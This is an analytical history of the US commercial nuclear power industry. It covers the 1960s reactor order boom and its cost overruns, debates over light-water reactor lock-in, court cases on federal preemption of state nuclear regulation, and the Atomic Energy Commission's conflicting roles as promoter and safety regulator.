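The figures for orders and cancellations are Montgomery and Quirk's. Other counts differ by one or two in some years. The last column is the average construction cost that utilities reported for plants entering service that year. Utilities had usually ordered these plants five to nine years earlier.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders canceled | Reported cost per kilowatt |
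|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 7 | 0 | – |
| 1966 | 21 | 0 | – |
| 1967 | 31 | 0 | – |
| 1968 | 16 | 0 | $192 |
| 1969 | 8 | 0 | $205 |
| 1970 | 15 | 1 | $127 |
| 1971 | 21 | 1 | $139 |
| 1972 | 38 | 5 | $217 |
| 1973 | 37 | 5 | $240 |
| 1974 | 33 | 11 | $329 |
| 1975 | 4 | 6 | $428 |
| 1976 | 3 | 10 | $560 |

Most of the 1966 orders came after General Electric had withdrawn its fixed price, and only one of the 1967 orders was for a turnkey plant. Utilities were now accepting the risk they had refused in 1962. They seem to have treated the turnkey prices as evidence of what a reactor cost, although these were only what the manufacturers had been willing to charge.

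Competition among manufacturers helped keep the offers attractive. Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering entered the market in 1966 and won ten orders between them the next year. All four companies promised savings from larger reactors. The TVA's 1966 order for two General Electric reactors of 1,065 megawatts each at Browns Ferry, Alabama, made the strongest impression. The TVA could buy some of the cheapest coal in the country, so other utilities concluded that if nuclear power could beat coal on price there, it could do so almost anywhere.

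Utilities were ordering reactors larger than anyone had run. In 1968 the average new order was for 926 megawatts, while the largest light-water reactor with at least a year of operation produced 200 megawatts, according to figures that Cowan takes from Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian. Manufacturers had been scaling up coal plants in the same way since the early 1950s, apparently with success. By the late 1960s the largest coal plants were breaking down more than utilities had expected, but utilities had already ordered many of the reactors.

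Utilities also needed more power of some kind. Electricity use had grown by about 7 percent a year for decades, doubling every ten years, and a blackout across the Northeast in November 1965 strengthened the case for reserve capacity. More utilities were joining power pools, which let them share electricity and sell the surplus from a very large plant. Concern about air pollution was making coal less attractive. Regulated utilities also had a financial reason to prefer reactors. Their permitted profit depended on how much capital they had invested, and a reactor needed more capital and less fuel than a coal plant.

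The AEC encouraged the optimism. In 1967 it forecast 80,000 to 110,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 1980, at least double its forecast of five years earlier. It also commissioned a cost estimate in 1968 that put a 1,000-megawatt plant at about $135 per kilowatt. The estimate assumed no inflation and an unrealistically low interest rate, and it was lower than utilities expected to pay.

Sporn called the result the "great bandwagon market," suggesting that utilities were copying one another. The speed of the boom fits this description. By the time Oyster Creek entered service in December 1969, about 45 utilities had built or ordered reactors, and about half of the utilities that invested in nuclear power bought only one. But companies facing the same prices and forecasts might have made the same choice independently. Montgomery and Quirk think most utilities chose sensibly on the information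 they had. This seems a little generous, because Sporn had warned about the prices in 1964, and General Electric admitted in its annual report for 1966 that it would lose more money on the turnkey plants.

### Rising costs and cancellations

The first problems were delays. Oyster Creek was more than two years late, partly because of cracked welds in the vessel that held the reactor core. Resources, a magazine on environmental and energy policy, reported that 22 of the 53 large reactors due by 1973 were behind schedule in June 1969, by an average of nine months. Only 14 of 113 large coal, oil and gas units were late. The nuclear share of new capacity orders fell from more than half in 1967 to about 15 percent in the first nine months of 1969. Jersey Central postponed its second reactor and chose an oil-fired unit.

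Orders recovered in the early 1970s, when new air-quality rules and rising coal prices made the alternatives less attractive. But utilities were still learning what the first wave of reactors would cost. Reactors ordered in 1966 cost about $240 per kilowatt on average, nearly twice the original estimate of $125. Those ordered in 1968 and finished by the end of 1976 cost about $460, three times their own original estimate.

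The reported costs for 1970 and 1971 understate what reactors cost to build, because most of the plants that opened in those years were turnkey plants and the manufacturers had absorbed the overruns. Comparing those years with the $560 of 1976 therefore exaggerates how fast the real cost rose. Excluding turnkey plants, the cost per kilowatt rose 136 percent from 1972 to 1976. Montgomery and Quirk calculate that general construction prices and interest rates would have accounted for an increase of perhaps 60 percent.

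Cancellations had several causes besides construction costs. In 1973 a Georgia utility deferred two reactors after failing to get a rate increase. After the oil embargo of 1973–1974, high energy prices and a recession slowed the growth in electricity demand to about 3 percent a year, and utilities no longer needed all the plants they had ordered. Reactors were easy to cut because they took so long to build and tied up so much money.

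The finished reactors were often still a good investment. In 1974, reactors that had opened the year before produced electricity for 14.6 mills per kilowatt-hour, including construction costs, compared with 18.4 mills for coal plants of the same age. Utilities that had bought early had done well, especially those with turnkey plants. But by 1975 the average estimated cost of a newly ordered reactor was almost $700 per kilowatt. Utilities ordered few more, and later canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1975.

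### Competing explanations for the cost increases

The bottlenecks that Montgomery and Quirk blame for most of the increases before 1970 included much more than the AEC's overloaded licensing staff. A trade survey that year on why reactors were late found that labor trouble had affected 28 plants, licensing delays 25, late delivery of pressure vessels 21 and public opposition 16. In 1969 Babcock & Wilcox's pressure vessel factory had almost stopped working. Shortages of skilled workers and equipment are not surprising, because the industry had received more than twice as many orders in two years as in the previous ten.

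Montgomery and Quirk give opponents of nuclear power a larger role after 1970, through new rules such as the environmental reviews that followed the Calvert Cliffs court ruling. Bupp and colleagues had gone further in 1974, finding that a plant's cost was closely related to how long it waited for its construction permit, but not to how long it took to build. They concluded that opponents had used licensing to make utilities pay for dangers that would otherwise have fallen on the public.

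However, a slow permit does not prove that opponents caused the higher cost, because a complicated design could both take longer to review and cost more to build. Opponents were also not the only source of stricter safety rules. Walker reports that the AEC's own staff was increasingly worried about the large, untested designs that the order boom had produced. In its 1974 study, the AEC estimated that the safety and environmental changes required between 1971 and 1973 cost about $90 per kilowatt, which was substantial but much less than the whole increase.

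The federal Energy Information Administration made a more detailed study in 1986, which Gillespie and colleagues summarize. It attributed about three-quarters of the inflation-adjusted increase to each plant using more labor, materials, equipment and land. The rest came from financing charges, longer construction and prices that rose faster than general inflation.

The study also tested the manufacturers' claim that larger plants would cost less per kilowatt. Among plants that took equally long to build, a 25 percent increase in size reduced the cost per kilowatt by 12 percent. But a plant that was 25 percent larger also took about 18 percent longer to build, and the delay raised its cost by 22 percent. Together, the two effects raised the cost per kilowatt by about 7 percent (0.88 × 1.22 = 1.07). The manufacturers were right that a bigger reactor could be cheaper in principle, but they had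 not allowed for how much harder it would be to build.

Utilities that managed their own construction had costs about 35 percent lower, but few had the staff to try. Most depended on outside builders, many of whom were also new to reactors. Utilities were also slow to recognize overruns. For reactors begun in 1968 and 1969, cost estimates were still about 17 percent too low when the plants were 90 percent complete.

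These results only partly fit Montgomery and Quirk's account. Later reactors needed more labor and material, which supports the idea that something more than delay was raising costs. But Gillespie and colleagues conclude that the existing data cannot show how much of the increase came from new rules and how much from complicated designs or poor management.

Comparisons with other countries might help explain American costs. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) published construction costs for more than half of the reactors ever built and found that costs in some countries, such as South Korea, were lower and more predictable. If so, American regulation or management would be more to blame than the technology. But Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, objected that nobody could check the South Korean figures because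 the data were not public. They also argued that the French figures came from an official study whose accounting understated the increase in costs.

### Did early choices lock in the light-water reactor?

Nearly all the reactors in the boom were light-water designs. Cowan argues that this type won because it had a head start, not because it was the best. In his account, when a technology improves with use, an early lead brings more orders, which bring more experience and lower costs. Eventually a rival can no longer catch up, even if it might have been better with the same attention.

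Light-water reactors got their head start from the Navy. By the end of 1960 it had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 more under construction, so Westinghouse and General Electric had far more practice with light-water reactors than with any other type. The turnkey contracts then worked like a private subsidy for these reactors. European governments took the American orders as proof that light water was economical, and their interest reassured American utilities.

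Early cost estimates had not shown light-water reactors to be clearly cheaper. A 1954 comparison put electricity from two light-water designs, the boiling-water and pressurized-water reactors, at 6.4 and 6.8 mills per kilowatt-hour, and electricity from a fast breeder at 6.5. A sodium-graphite reactor was the most expensive at 10.3, but the engineer who summarized the studies thought even that difference might be within the margin of error. Cowan also cites the better operating record of heavy-water reactors, the type Canada developed, although he concedes that the gap shrinks when he compares national averages.

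One reply to Cowan is that light-water reactors did best in the AEC's trials. The Breakthrough Journal makes the related point that utilities had little reason to take on an unfamiliar design while they could buy conventional reactors at a competitive price. Both points explain why a utility would choose light water in the 1960s, but they do not really answer Cowan, because the Navy's earlier spending was one reason light water was ready first.

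European experience is a harder test for his theory. Britain and France spent fifteen years promoting gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactors, and Nuclear Engineering International notes that gas-cooled reactors at first seemed likely to dominate. Yet France sold the last gas-graphite plant, to Spain, in 1967, according to a passage from Bupp and Derian in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*. An early lead and government support were therefore not enough by themselves. Canada, however, continued with its heavy-water design, so a country willing to keep paying for an alternative could escape the lock-in.

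Cowan makes a good case that American utilities never had a fair choice among mature designs, but it is less clear that another design would have saved them money. The one large exception to light-water designs among the orders of 1965 was Fort St. Vrain in Colorado, a gas-cooled reactor from General Atomics. Its estimated cost rose from $209 per kilowatt in 1967 to $694 in 1975, much as the costs of the light-water plants did. One plant, the first of its size, is too little evidence to judge what the design might have cost after years of practice, but its owner had no more protection from rising costs than the utilities that bought light-water reactors.

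## Federal control of nuclear safety and the limits on state regulation

Utilities that ordered reactors in the 1960s answered to state governments as well as the AEC. States had long set electricity prices, approved power plants and protected public health. In section 271 of the 1954 Act, Congress preserved their authority over the generation, sale and transmission of nuclear electricity. It made the AEC responsible for protecting the public from reactors but did not specify whether states could add their own safety rules.

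The U.S. Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, so federal law preempts any state law that conflicts with it. Heflin (2023), in *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power*, explains that courts also infer preemption when Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it left no room for the states. In such a field, even a state law that agrees with the federal rules can be invalid. Most of the nuclear cases were about how far the field reserved to the federal government extended.

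### The 1959 amendment

Most states were eager for reactors in the 1950s, but they expected a share in regulating them. The nation's governors declared in 1955 that protecting their citizens' safety was the states' duty. The AEC feared that states would adopt conflicting rules. The NRC's *The States and Atomic Regulation* quotes Commissioner Libby's worry that states would start regulating "before they know an isotope from a cow." Price, the AEC's head of licensing, wanted a federal law to limit the states' role.

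The AEC strengthened the states' case when it refused to show Michigan's governor the Safeguards Committee's letter on the Fermi reactor. In 1958 a bill in the Arizona legislature would have banned reactors within sixty miles of any city of more than 10,000 people. It died in committee, but that December Minnesota's Board of Health began requiring reactor owners to get its approval before building or operating a plant.

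In 1957 the AEC had drafted a bill under which it and the states would set and enforce radiation standards side by side. It later decided that this would use up scarce experts on duplicate work and make companies satisfy two regulators. Safety might even suffer if each regulator assumed the other was doing the job. The AEC's next draft assigned each activity to one regulator, and Congress passed it in September 1959 as section 274 of the Act. Its main provisions were:

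- **Section 274(b)** let a governor sign an agreement to take over regulation of radioisotopes, natural uranium and thorium, and amounts of special nuclear material too small to sustain a chain reaction.
- **Section 274(c)** kept the construction and operation of reactors under the AEC, along with imports, exports, ocean dumping and any waste the AEC judged too hazardous to hand over.
- **Section 274(k)** preserved state authority to regulate "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards."

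Congress knew that this left the status of Minnesota's rule unclear. At the hearings, the Joint Committee's counsel asked whether the bill should state outright that only the federal government could license reactors. An AEC lawyer replied that it was almost impossible to define exactly where federal authority ended, and that the courts could settle the details later. The committee's report called reactor licensing the AEC's "exclusive responsibility," but the word "exclusive" did not appear in the statute.

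Few states hurried to sign agreements. Some lacked trained staff, and four, including Michigan, objected that signing would concede a federal power they disputed. Kentucky became the first agreement state in February 1962, after a disagreement over waste. The AEC had wanted to keep control of land burial because it doubted that states could supervise a site for the long term, but it gave in after southern governors protested. By May 1964 Kentucky had licensed a commercial burial site, Maxey Flats, which held more than 100,000 cubic feet of low-level waste. Radioactive material later leaked from the site, which closed in 1977 and became a federal Superfund cleanup. The AEC's doubts were justified in that case, although about forty states now regulate materials under agreements.

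### Minnesota's limits on radioactive discharges

Minnesota dropped its 1958 licensing rule but tried again a decade later. Northern States Power was building the Monticello plant on the Mississippi River, about forty miles upstream of Minneapolis and St. Paul. Like other reactors, the plant would release small amounts of radioactive gas and liquid. In May 1969 Price told Minnesota's Pollution Control Agency that states had no authority over these discharges. The agency issued its own permit on May 20 anyway. According to a Michigan Law Review note, *Jurisdiction--Atomic Energy--Federal Pre-emption and State Regulation*, the permit limited discharges to about 2 percent of what the AEC allowed.

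The company sued. Both sides agreed that the plant could not start up without violating some of the state's conditions, and that complying would require substantial changes to it. They also agreed that the case would not address whether either set of limits was adequate. The company described the conditions as practically impossible to meet in the foreseeable future (*Northern States Power Co. v. Minnesota*, U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 1970). Yet by May 1970 it had agreed to install equipment to meet the state's limits on gases, according to a Minneapolis Tribune editorial shared by McElroy (1970), a vice president of the company. Minnesota therefore got part of what it wanted before any court ruled.

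The company won in the trial court and again, by two to one, on appeal. In the Eighth Circuit's *Northern States Power Company v. the State of Minnesota* (1971), Chief Judge Matthes conceded that Congress had never expressly barred states from regulating discharges, but he inferred a bar from section 274. He reasoned that if states already had power over radiation hazards, they would not have needed agreements to acquire it, and the exception for "other" purposes in section 274(k) would have been pointless. He also treated discharges as part of a plant's operation, which section 274(c) reserved to the AEC. The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed in 1972 without an opinion.

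Judge Van Oosterhout dissented. Courts normally let state health and safety laws stand unless Congress has clearly displaced them, and he pointed out that Congress had considered doing so expressly in 1959 but had not. Section 274(c) required the AEC to keep responsibility for reactors, but that did not necessarily stop a state from setting stricter requirements. Matthes had the better evidence of what Congress intended, because the committee's report rejected dual regulation of radiation hazards, though Van Oosterhout was right that Congress could have avoided the dispute by stating its intent clearly in the statute.

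The next year, the Illinois Appellate Court struck down a similar Illinois law in *Common Wealth Edison Co. v. Pollution Control Board* (1972), finding the Minnesota ruling conclusive.

The Minnesota ruling also raised doubts about state laws that had little to do with discharges. *Preemption Under the Atomic Energy Act*, an Environmental Law Reporter comment, notes that the Eighth Circuit could have relied on section 274(k) alone, since Minnesota was plainly trying to protect people from radiation. The court also read section 274(c) as giving the AEC sole authority over construction and operation, which cast doubt on any state law that kept a utility from building a reactor, whatever the law's purpose.

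### California's moratorium

In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until a state commission found that a federally approved technology existed for permanently disposing of high-level waste. Reactor owners had expected to send their spent fuel to reprocessing plants, so they had built only small storage pools. Reprocessing did not develop as planned, and the fuel stayed in those pools. The Supreme Court said that the waste might leak and harm people, and that a plant with a full pool might have to shut down, which would make the savings from its electricity uncertain.

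Two utilities sued, and a federal trial judge ruled for them, but the Supreme Court unanimously upheld California's moratorium in *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983). Justice Byron White held that Congress had divided authority since 1954, with the federal government controlling nuclear safety and states deciding economic questions such as whether they needed another power plant and what kind to approve. White accepted California's claim that its purpose was economic. He also found no conflict with the NRC, whose licenses permitted utilities to build reactors but did not require them to. He wrote that Congress wanted to promote nuclear power, but not "at all costs."

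Tarlock (1983), in *California Need Not Go Nuclear*, reports that the ruling surprised many observers because the Court had usually deferred to the NRC. The ruling's weak point was that it made a law's validity depend on its purpose. A legislature worried about leaking waste could pass the same moratorium as one worried about electricity bills, but only the second law would be valid. In a separate opinion, Justice Harry Blackmun argued that even a moratorium based on safety should stand. In his view, Congress had taken over only the question of how to build and run a plant safely, and states could still consider safety when choosing between nuclear power and other sources. This rule is more workable because courts would not have to guess why legislators voted as they did, but only Justice John Paul Stevens joined Blackmun's opinion.

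Other states have used the same freedom. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) dates the first restrictions to Rhode Island in 1974 and names the lack of a federal waste repository as a main reason for them. The Department of Energy lists Minnesota as banning new reactors outright, while Massachusetts requires voter approval. Minnesota can therefore refuse new reactors even though it cannot require a reactor to be cleaner than federal rules do. Wisconsin, Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia repealed their restrictions between 2016 and 2022.

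### Damages and mining

Karen Silkwood tested plutonium samples at a Kerr-McGee fuel plant in Oklahoma. Over three days in November 1974, monitors repeatedly detected plutonium on her body, and a company team then found it in her apartment. She died in a car crash the following week. Her father sued under Oklahoma law, and a jury awarded $505,000 for the contamination and $10 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company and deter others.

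Kerr-McGee argued that punishing a company for unsafe conduct was another way of regulating safety. The evidence on its conduct was mixed. It could not account for 4.4 kilograms of the plutonium it had received over about four years, slightly more than the permitted 0.5 percent. But federal officials who investigated the Silkwood incident found only one violation, a failure to record the dates of two urine samples. The company could therefore argue that Oklahoma was punishing it for conduct that federal inspectors had largely accepted.

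In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court voted five to four to allow punitive damages under state law. Justice White wrote for the majority that Congress had passed the Price-Anderson Act assuming that victims would sue under state law, and had created no federal remedy to replace those suits. He acknowledged tension between exclusive federal safety regulation and state damages, but concluded that Congress had been willing to "tolerate" it. Courts should block an award only if it conflicted irreconcilably with federal standards or frustrated the purpose of federal law.

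Blackmun dissented. He wrote that Congress had kept states out of safety regulation because it doubted their expertise, yet the ruling let a jury punish a company for ignoring whatever precautions the jury thought adequate. His objection has some merit, because a company facing a $10 million verdict will change its practices much as it would under a regulation. But the opposite ruling would have left people injured by a licensed plant with less protection than people injured by almost any other business. The case went back to the lower courts, and Kerr-McGee settled in 1986 for $1.38 million.

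In 1988, Congress narrowed the effect of the ruling by making lawsuits over nuclear accidents federal cases, which apply state law only where it is consistent with the Price-Anderson Act. Several appeals courts have since held that a plant meets its duty of care if it stays within federal radiation limits, so juries in those courts can no longer set their own limits.

*Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019) concerned an earlier stage, uranium mining, which Virginia had banned since the early 1980s. A company that wanted to mine a large deposit in the south of the state argued that the ban was really about radiation from processing the ore and storing the waste, which the NRC regulated. The Supreme Court upheld the ban by six to three. The 1954 Act regulates uranium only after it is removed from the ground, so mining on private land was outside the area reserved for federal regulation.

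The six justices disagreed about motive. Justice Neil Gorsuch and two others refused to search for a hidden purpose behind a law about mining, partly because legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and two others thought the case did not require such a broad discussion. Chief Justice John Roberts argued in dissent that a state should not be able to control a federally regulated activity by banning the step before it. Because no five justices agreed on the role of motive, the test from the California case remained in force.

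### Applying the rule to a state law

Under the two-part test Heflin describes, federal law preempts a state law if the state law's purpose is radiation safety, or if it has a "direct and substantial" effect on the safety of building and operating a plant. *Virginia Uranium* adds that preemption applies only if the state is regulating something inside the federal field.

Suppose a state ordered reactor owners to move spent fuel from cooling pools into dry steel and concrete casks after five years. If legislators passed the law because they feared a fire in a crowded pool, it would fail for the same reason as Minnesota's discharge limits. If they passed it to save customers the cost of a shutdown when a pool filled up, the purpose would be lawful. But the law would still dictate how the owner of a working plant handled radioactive fuel, so it would probably fail because of its effect. California's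 1976 law contained a similar storage requirement, but the Supreme Court declined to rule on it because nobody yet knew how the state would apply it.

The state would have better options. It could approve no new reactors until it was satisfied that fuel storage would not disrupt the electricity supply. Its utility commission could refuse to let a company charge customers for a shutdown that better planning would have prevented. If a pool leaked into a neighbor's well, the neighbor could sue for damages.

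Stating an economic purpose does not always save a state law from federal preemption. Vermont passed laws that let its legislature block the Vermont Yankee plant from running past 2012, and defended them as economic measures. The courts examined the legislative record, which included a suggestion that lawmakers find another word for safety. In 2013 a federal appeals court held that federal law preempted the measures. The owner closed the plant the next year anyway because it was losing money.

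### One national standard or several?

The Eighth Circuit thought a single agency had to balance safety against industrial progress. States could be "so overprotective" that they stifled nuclear power, and the effects would reach other states. The Monticello plant would supply an interstate grid, and its builder, reactor vessel and fuel came from three other states. If each state set its own limits, manufacturers could not sell a standard design across the country.

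This argument was weaker in practice than in principle in the 1960s, because the AEC was already reviewing nearly every plant as a separate design. But experts were scarce, and a state with two or three specialists could not have repeated the AEC's review of a whole reactor, though it could more easily have measured a plant's discharges.

The argument for letting states set stricter limits is that it puts pressure on a complacent national regulator. Changes in the AEC's limits offer some evidence for this. At the time of the Minnesota dispute, its rules allowed a member of the public to receive up to 500 millirem a year from a plant. In December 1970 it told owners to keep discharges as low as practicable. The following June it proposed that light-water reactors limit the dose to a person at the plant boundary to about 5 millirem a year, or 1 percent of the old limit. The NRC adopted a final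 version in 1975.

A limit on dose can't be compared directly with a limit on discharges, but the AEC's proposal was at least roughly as strict as the 2 percent Minnesota had asked for. The company had called such limits impossible in 1969, but the federal government soon considered similar ones practical.

It is harder to tell how much Minnesota contributed to the change. Two scientists at the AEC's Livermore laboratory, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, were arguing publicly that the radiation exposure allowed under the old limits could cause thousands of cancer deaths, and reactors already released much less than the rules allowed. Supporters of a national standard can also point out that the AEC tightened its limits even though no state could force it to. But seven states and a group of southern governors had backed Minnesota in court, and the AEC had reason to show that it did not need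 the states' help. After the Supreme Court affirmed the ruling, a state could still complain about federal limits but could not put stricter ones into a permit.

In 1977 Congress gave states back some authority by amending the Clean Air Act to cover radioactive air pollution and let them set stricter limits than the federal ones. *State regulation of nuclear power* notes that other federal laws also give states and local governments a role in some radiological matters. These laws suggest that uniform standards were less essential than the Eighth Circuit had supposed.

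### Shoreham and emergency planning

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC required each plant to have an emergency plan for the area within about ten miles. Evacuating people takes police, roads and school buses, which state and local governments control. The NRC's power to approve reactors did not let it order those governments to help with an evacuation, for example by directing traffic.

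The Long Island Lighting Company was then finishing the Shoreham plant in Suffolk County, New York. In February 1983 the county legislature concluded that residents could not evacuate safely under any plan, because those living east of the plant would have to drive toward it to leave the island. The county refused to take part in evacuation planning, and Governor Mario Cuomo supported it.

The company wrote a plan that used its own employees to direct traffic, but a state court ruled in 1985 that the company had no authority to perform police functions. Federal courts let the county stay out of the planning. When the county made it a crime to test the company's plan without permission, a federal judge struck down the law. So a local government could withhold its help but could not stop the company from showing the NRC that it could manage without that help.

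In 1987 the NRC changed its rules to assume that officials who refused to plan would still do their best in a real emergency. The following year President Ronald Reagan authorized federal agencies to step in where local governments would not cooperate. In April 1989 the NRC licensed Shoreham to run at full power.

By then the company had agreed to give up the plant, which had run only at low power for tests. Shoreham had cost about $5.5 billion, compared with an original estimate of less than $100 million. The state utility commission had refused to let the company charge customers for about $1.4 billion that the commission blamed on poor management. Under a settlement with Cuomo, the company sold the plant to a state agency for one dollar and received a series of rate increases.

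The Seabrook plant in New Hampshire suggests that New York's refusal to plan for an evacuation would not have stopped Shoreham by itself. Part of Seabrook's emergency zone was in Massachusetts, whose governor, Michael Dukakis, also refused to cooperate. The NRC accepted the owners' plan under its new rule and licensed the plant in 1990, and Seabrook is still running. New York had more leverage because it controlled the electricity rates of a company that badly needed money. Its refusal to help with evacuation delayed Shoreham for years while interest on the debt grew, and Long Island electricity customers paid for most of a plant that never supplied them with commercial power.

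## One agency as promoter and regulator

Because the courts kept states out of reactor safety, the public depended for its safety on the AEC, which was also building up the reactor industry. The 1954 Act required the AEC both to encourage "widespread participation" in the peaceful uses of atomic energy and to protect the public from radiation. Walker finds that promotion and weapons work took up most of the AEC's attention and money.

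Combining promotion and regulation in one agency seemed sensible in 1954. Most of the people who understood reactors worked for the AEC or its contractors, and no private reactor industry existed yet. Officials also thought safety would help promotion, since one bad accident could set the industry back for years. They worried at least as much about overregulation. In 1955 Commissioner Libby warned that "unnecessary regulation" could kill the new technology at birth.

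After the AEC withheld the Safeguards Committee's letter on the Fermi reactor in 1956, Senator Anderson had the Joint Committee's staff study whether to create a separate safety agency. The staff advised against it, mainly because an agency that only regulated would have trouble recruiting qualified people, according to Walker and Wellock.

### Budgets, staff and the Joint Committee

At first the AEC's regulatory staff reported to the general manager, who also ran its reactor development programs. In 1961 the AEC put the staff under a director of regulation, Harold Price, who reported directly to the commissioners. But the commissioners were still responsible for both promotion and safety, and Price could only advise on reactors the AEC owned.

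Price did not control the money for safety research either. In the late 1960s the AEC moved funds from research on light-water reactor safety to the fast breeder reactor, which its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, called a national priority. Price's staff and the Safeguards Committee objected. Utilities were ordering light-water reactors, and Price's caseload was growing far faster than his staff.

The Joint Committee added to the pressure. By the early 1960s it authorized the AEC's entire budget. Other agencies could play one committee or chamber off against another, but the AEC answered only to the Joint Committee. The committee wanted reactors to be safe, but it often complained that licensing held the industry back. Representative Holifield, one of its two alternating chairmen, accused opponents of nuclear power of "scare tactics." Walker reports that the AEC rarely defied the committee in the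 1960s. A separate safety agency that answered to the same committee would probably have felt much of the same pressure.

### The unpublished accident study

In the summer of 1964 the AEC began updating WASH-740, its 1957 study of a major reactor accident. The Joint Committee was preparing to renew the Price-Anderson Act and wanted to know whether such an accident had become less likely and how much damage it could do. Brookhaven National Laboratory again estimated the damage, and Clifford Beck of the AEC's regulatory staff wrote about the probability.

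By early 1965 Brookhaven's worst-case damage estimate had risen from $7 billion to $17 billion. Significant radioactivity could cover 10,000 to 100,000 square kilometers, the upper figure being nearly the area of Kentucky. Beck's draft suggested that the chance of a disaster might be as low as one in a billion per reactor per year, but this figure, like the 1957 estimate, was expert opinion. He also noted hundreds of minor incidents over the previous seven years, including several in which cracks or corrosion could have led to a serious accident.

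Beck showed the drafts to a committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade association. Its chairman, Harold Vann, asked whether the results meant that utilities should stop building reactors. A Brookhaven investigator said no, but added that "complete reliance" had to be placed on the plants' safety equipment. Vann later suggested that the AEC send Congress only a brief statement.

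The commissioners first heard about the results in March 1965, and one of them, John Palfrey, argued for publishing the study. He pointed out that the AEC was considering reactors in cities because it trusted their safety equipment, while asking Congress for indemnity because companies would not accept the risk. He argued that withholding the study would make this look even worse. The other commissioners preferred a letter, and Palfrey eventually went along.

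In June Seaborg showed Holifield a draft and then sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter. It reported that accidents had become even less likely but that the damage could be "substantially more" than in the 1957 study. The letter gave no figures and did not mention Brookhaven's drafts.

The letter was accurate, but the AEC then misled people about the study. Commissioner James Ramey persuaded the trade journal *Nucleonics* not to report on it. In August, Palfrey told David Pesonen, who had led the campaign against the Bodega Bay reactor, that "no new report is in existence or contemplated." That October, in *The Nation*, Pesonen accused the AEC of suppressing the study. The AEC released the working papers in 1973, under threat of a lawsuit.

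Walker thinks the AEC had good reason to fear that opponents would use the figures to alarm people. He also finds that the update gave engineers no vital new information, because it suffered from the same lack of data as the original. But he calls the decision "inept as well as ill-advised" and concludes that the AEC's commitment to nuclear power compromised its work as a regulator. The strongest evidence is that the AEC consulted the industry about the drafts while telling the public that no report existed.

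### The core cooling tests and hearings

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown because its radioactive material continues to decay. If a large pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, this heat could melt the core. Plants therefore had emergency core cooling systems to pump in more water. Experts thought the containment of the small reactors of the 1950s would hold even if the core melted.

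In 1967 an AEC task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory reported that melted fuel in the large new plants might escape the containment, either by burning through the concrete floor or by causing an explosion that broke the structure. Public safety now depended much more on the emergency cooling system, but engineers had little experimental evidence that it would work. The AEC was building the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) reactor in Idaho to provide that evidence, but it was years behind schedule, partly because of budget cuts.

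In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran smaller tests to help design LOFT. Their electrically heated core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the same break. The model was too different from a real reactor to prove that real cooling systems would fail. But the researchers had not expected this result, so it cast doubt on the calculations the AEC used to judge those systems.

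The AEC tried to keep the results quiet and did not tell even the Joint Committee. Seaborg was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder reactor, and utilities were demanding faster licenses. But the AEC also acted on the results. Price assigned a task force to the problem, and Seaborg asked the White House budget office for more money for light-water safety research, which he had never done. In June 1971, before the task force had finished, the AEC published interim rules for emergency cooling. The rules limited the temperature of the fuel's metal casing in an accident to 2,300°F and forced some plants to run at lower power.

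The Union of Concerned Scientists called the AEC's interim rules "operationally vague and meaningless," and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared its doubts. The AEC decided to settle the question for all plants in one hearing, which ran from January 1972 to July 1973. The transcript filled more than 22,000 pages and showed that the AEC's experts disagreed about the rules. The final rule made modest changes, including lowering the temperature limit to 2,200°F.

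In December 1978, in the first loss-of-coolant test with nuclear fuel at LOFT, the core stayed cooler than computer models had predicted. This suggests the AEC's staff was probably right that existing designs were not fundamentally flawed. But in 1971 nobody had the evidence to be sure, partly because the AEC had spent the money on the breeder reactor instead.

### The Calvert Cliffs ruling

The National Environmental Policy Act, which Nixon signed on January 1, 1970, required federal agencies to consider how their decisions would affect the environment. The AEC knew environmental reviews would take staff away from safety work and could greatly lengthen licensing. It also thought nuclear power was cleaner than coal. Its response, unlike the accident study, was public. In December 1970 it proposed to rely on other agencies' environmental findings. Licensing boards would consider the environment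 only if someone raised the issue, and they would not consider it at all in cases before March 1971.

Environmental groups sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. In July 1971 a federal appeals court wrote that the AEC's narrow reading of the National Environmental Policy Act "makes a mockery of the Act." It held that the agency had to weigh environmental harm independently, even when nobody contested a license.

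The AEC had already lost support among environmentalists over waste heat. Nuclear plants warmed rivers more than coal plants did because they used steam less efficiently. The AEC said it had no authority to regulate this heat, and the courts agreed. But unless the same rules applied to coal plants, it opposed bills that would have given it that authority, because it feared they would put nuclear power at a competitive disadvantage. Competitiveness was a concern for a promoter of nuclear power rather than for a safety regulator.

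James Schlesinger, who replaced Seaborg that summer, and the other commissioners decided not to appeal the ruling. In October he told an industry audience not to expect the AEC to fight the industry's political and commercial battles. He said the agency would act as "a referee serving the public interest." Utilities complained about the delays the ruling would cause. Many environmentalists approved of Schlesinger's speech, but it didn't end their disputes with the AEC.

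### How much did promotion weaken safety?

Walker and Wellock judge the AEC less harshly than its critics did. They think it saw promotion as more urgent than safety, but not more important. Its staff used the best scientific advice available, required backup equipment and assumed bad conditions when judging designs. The AEC also admitted that a serious accident was possible. In 1967 Beck told the Joint Committee that nobody could say "with full certainty" that one would not happen. Walker and Wellock describe some of the AEC's opponents as well informed and others as one-sided and inaccurate.

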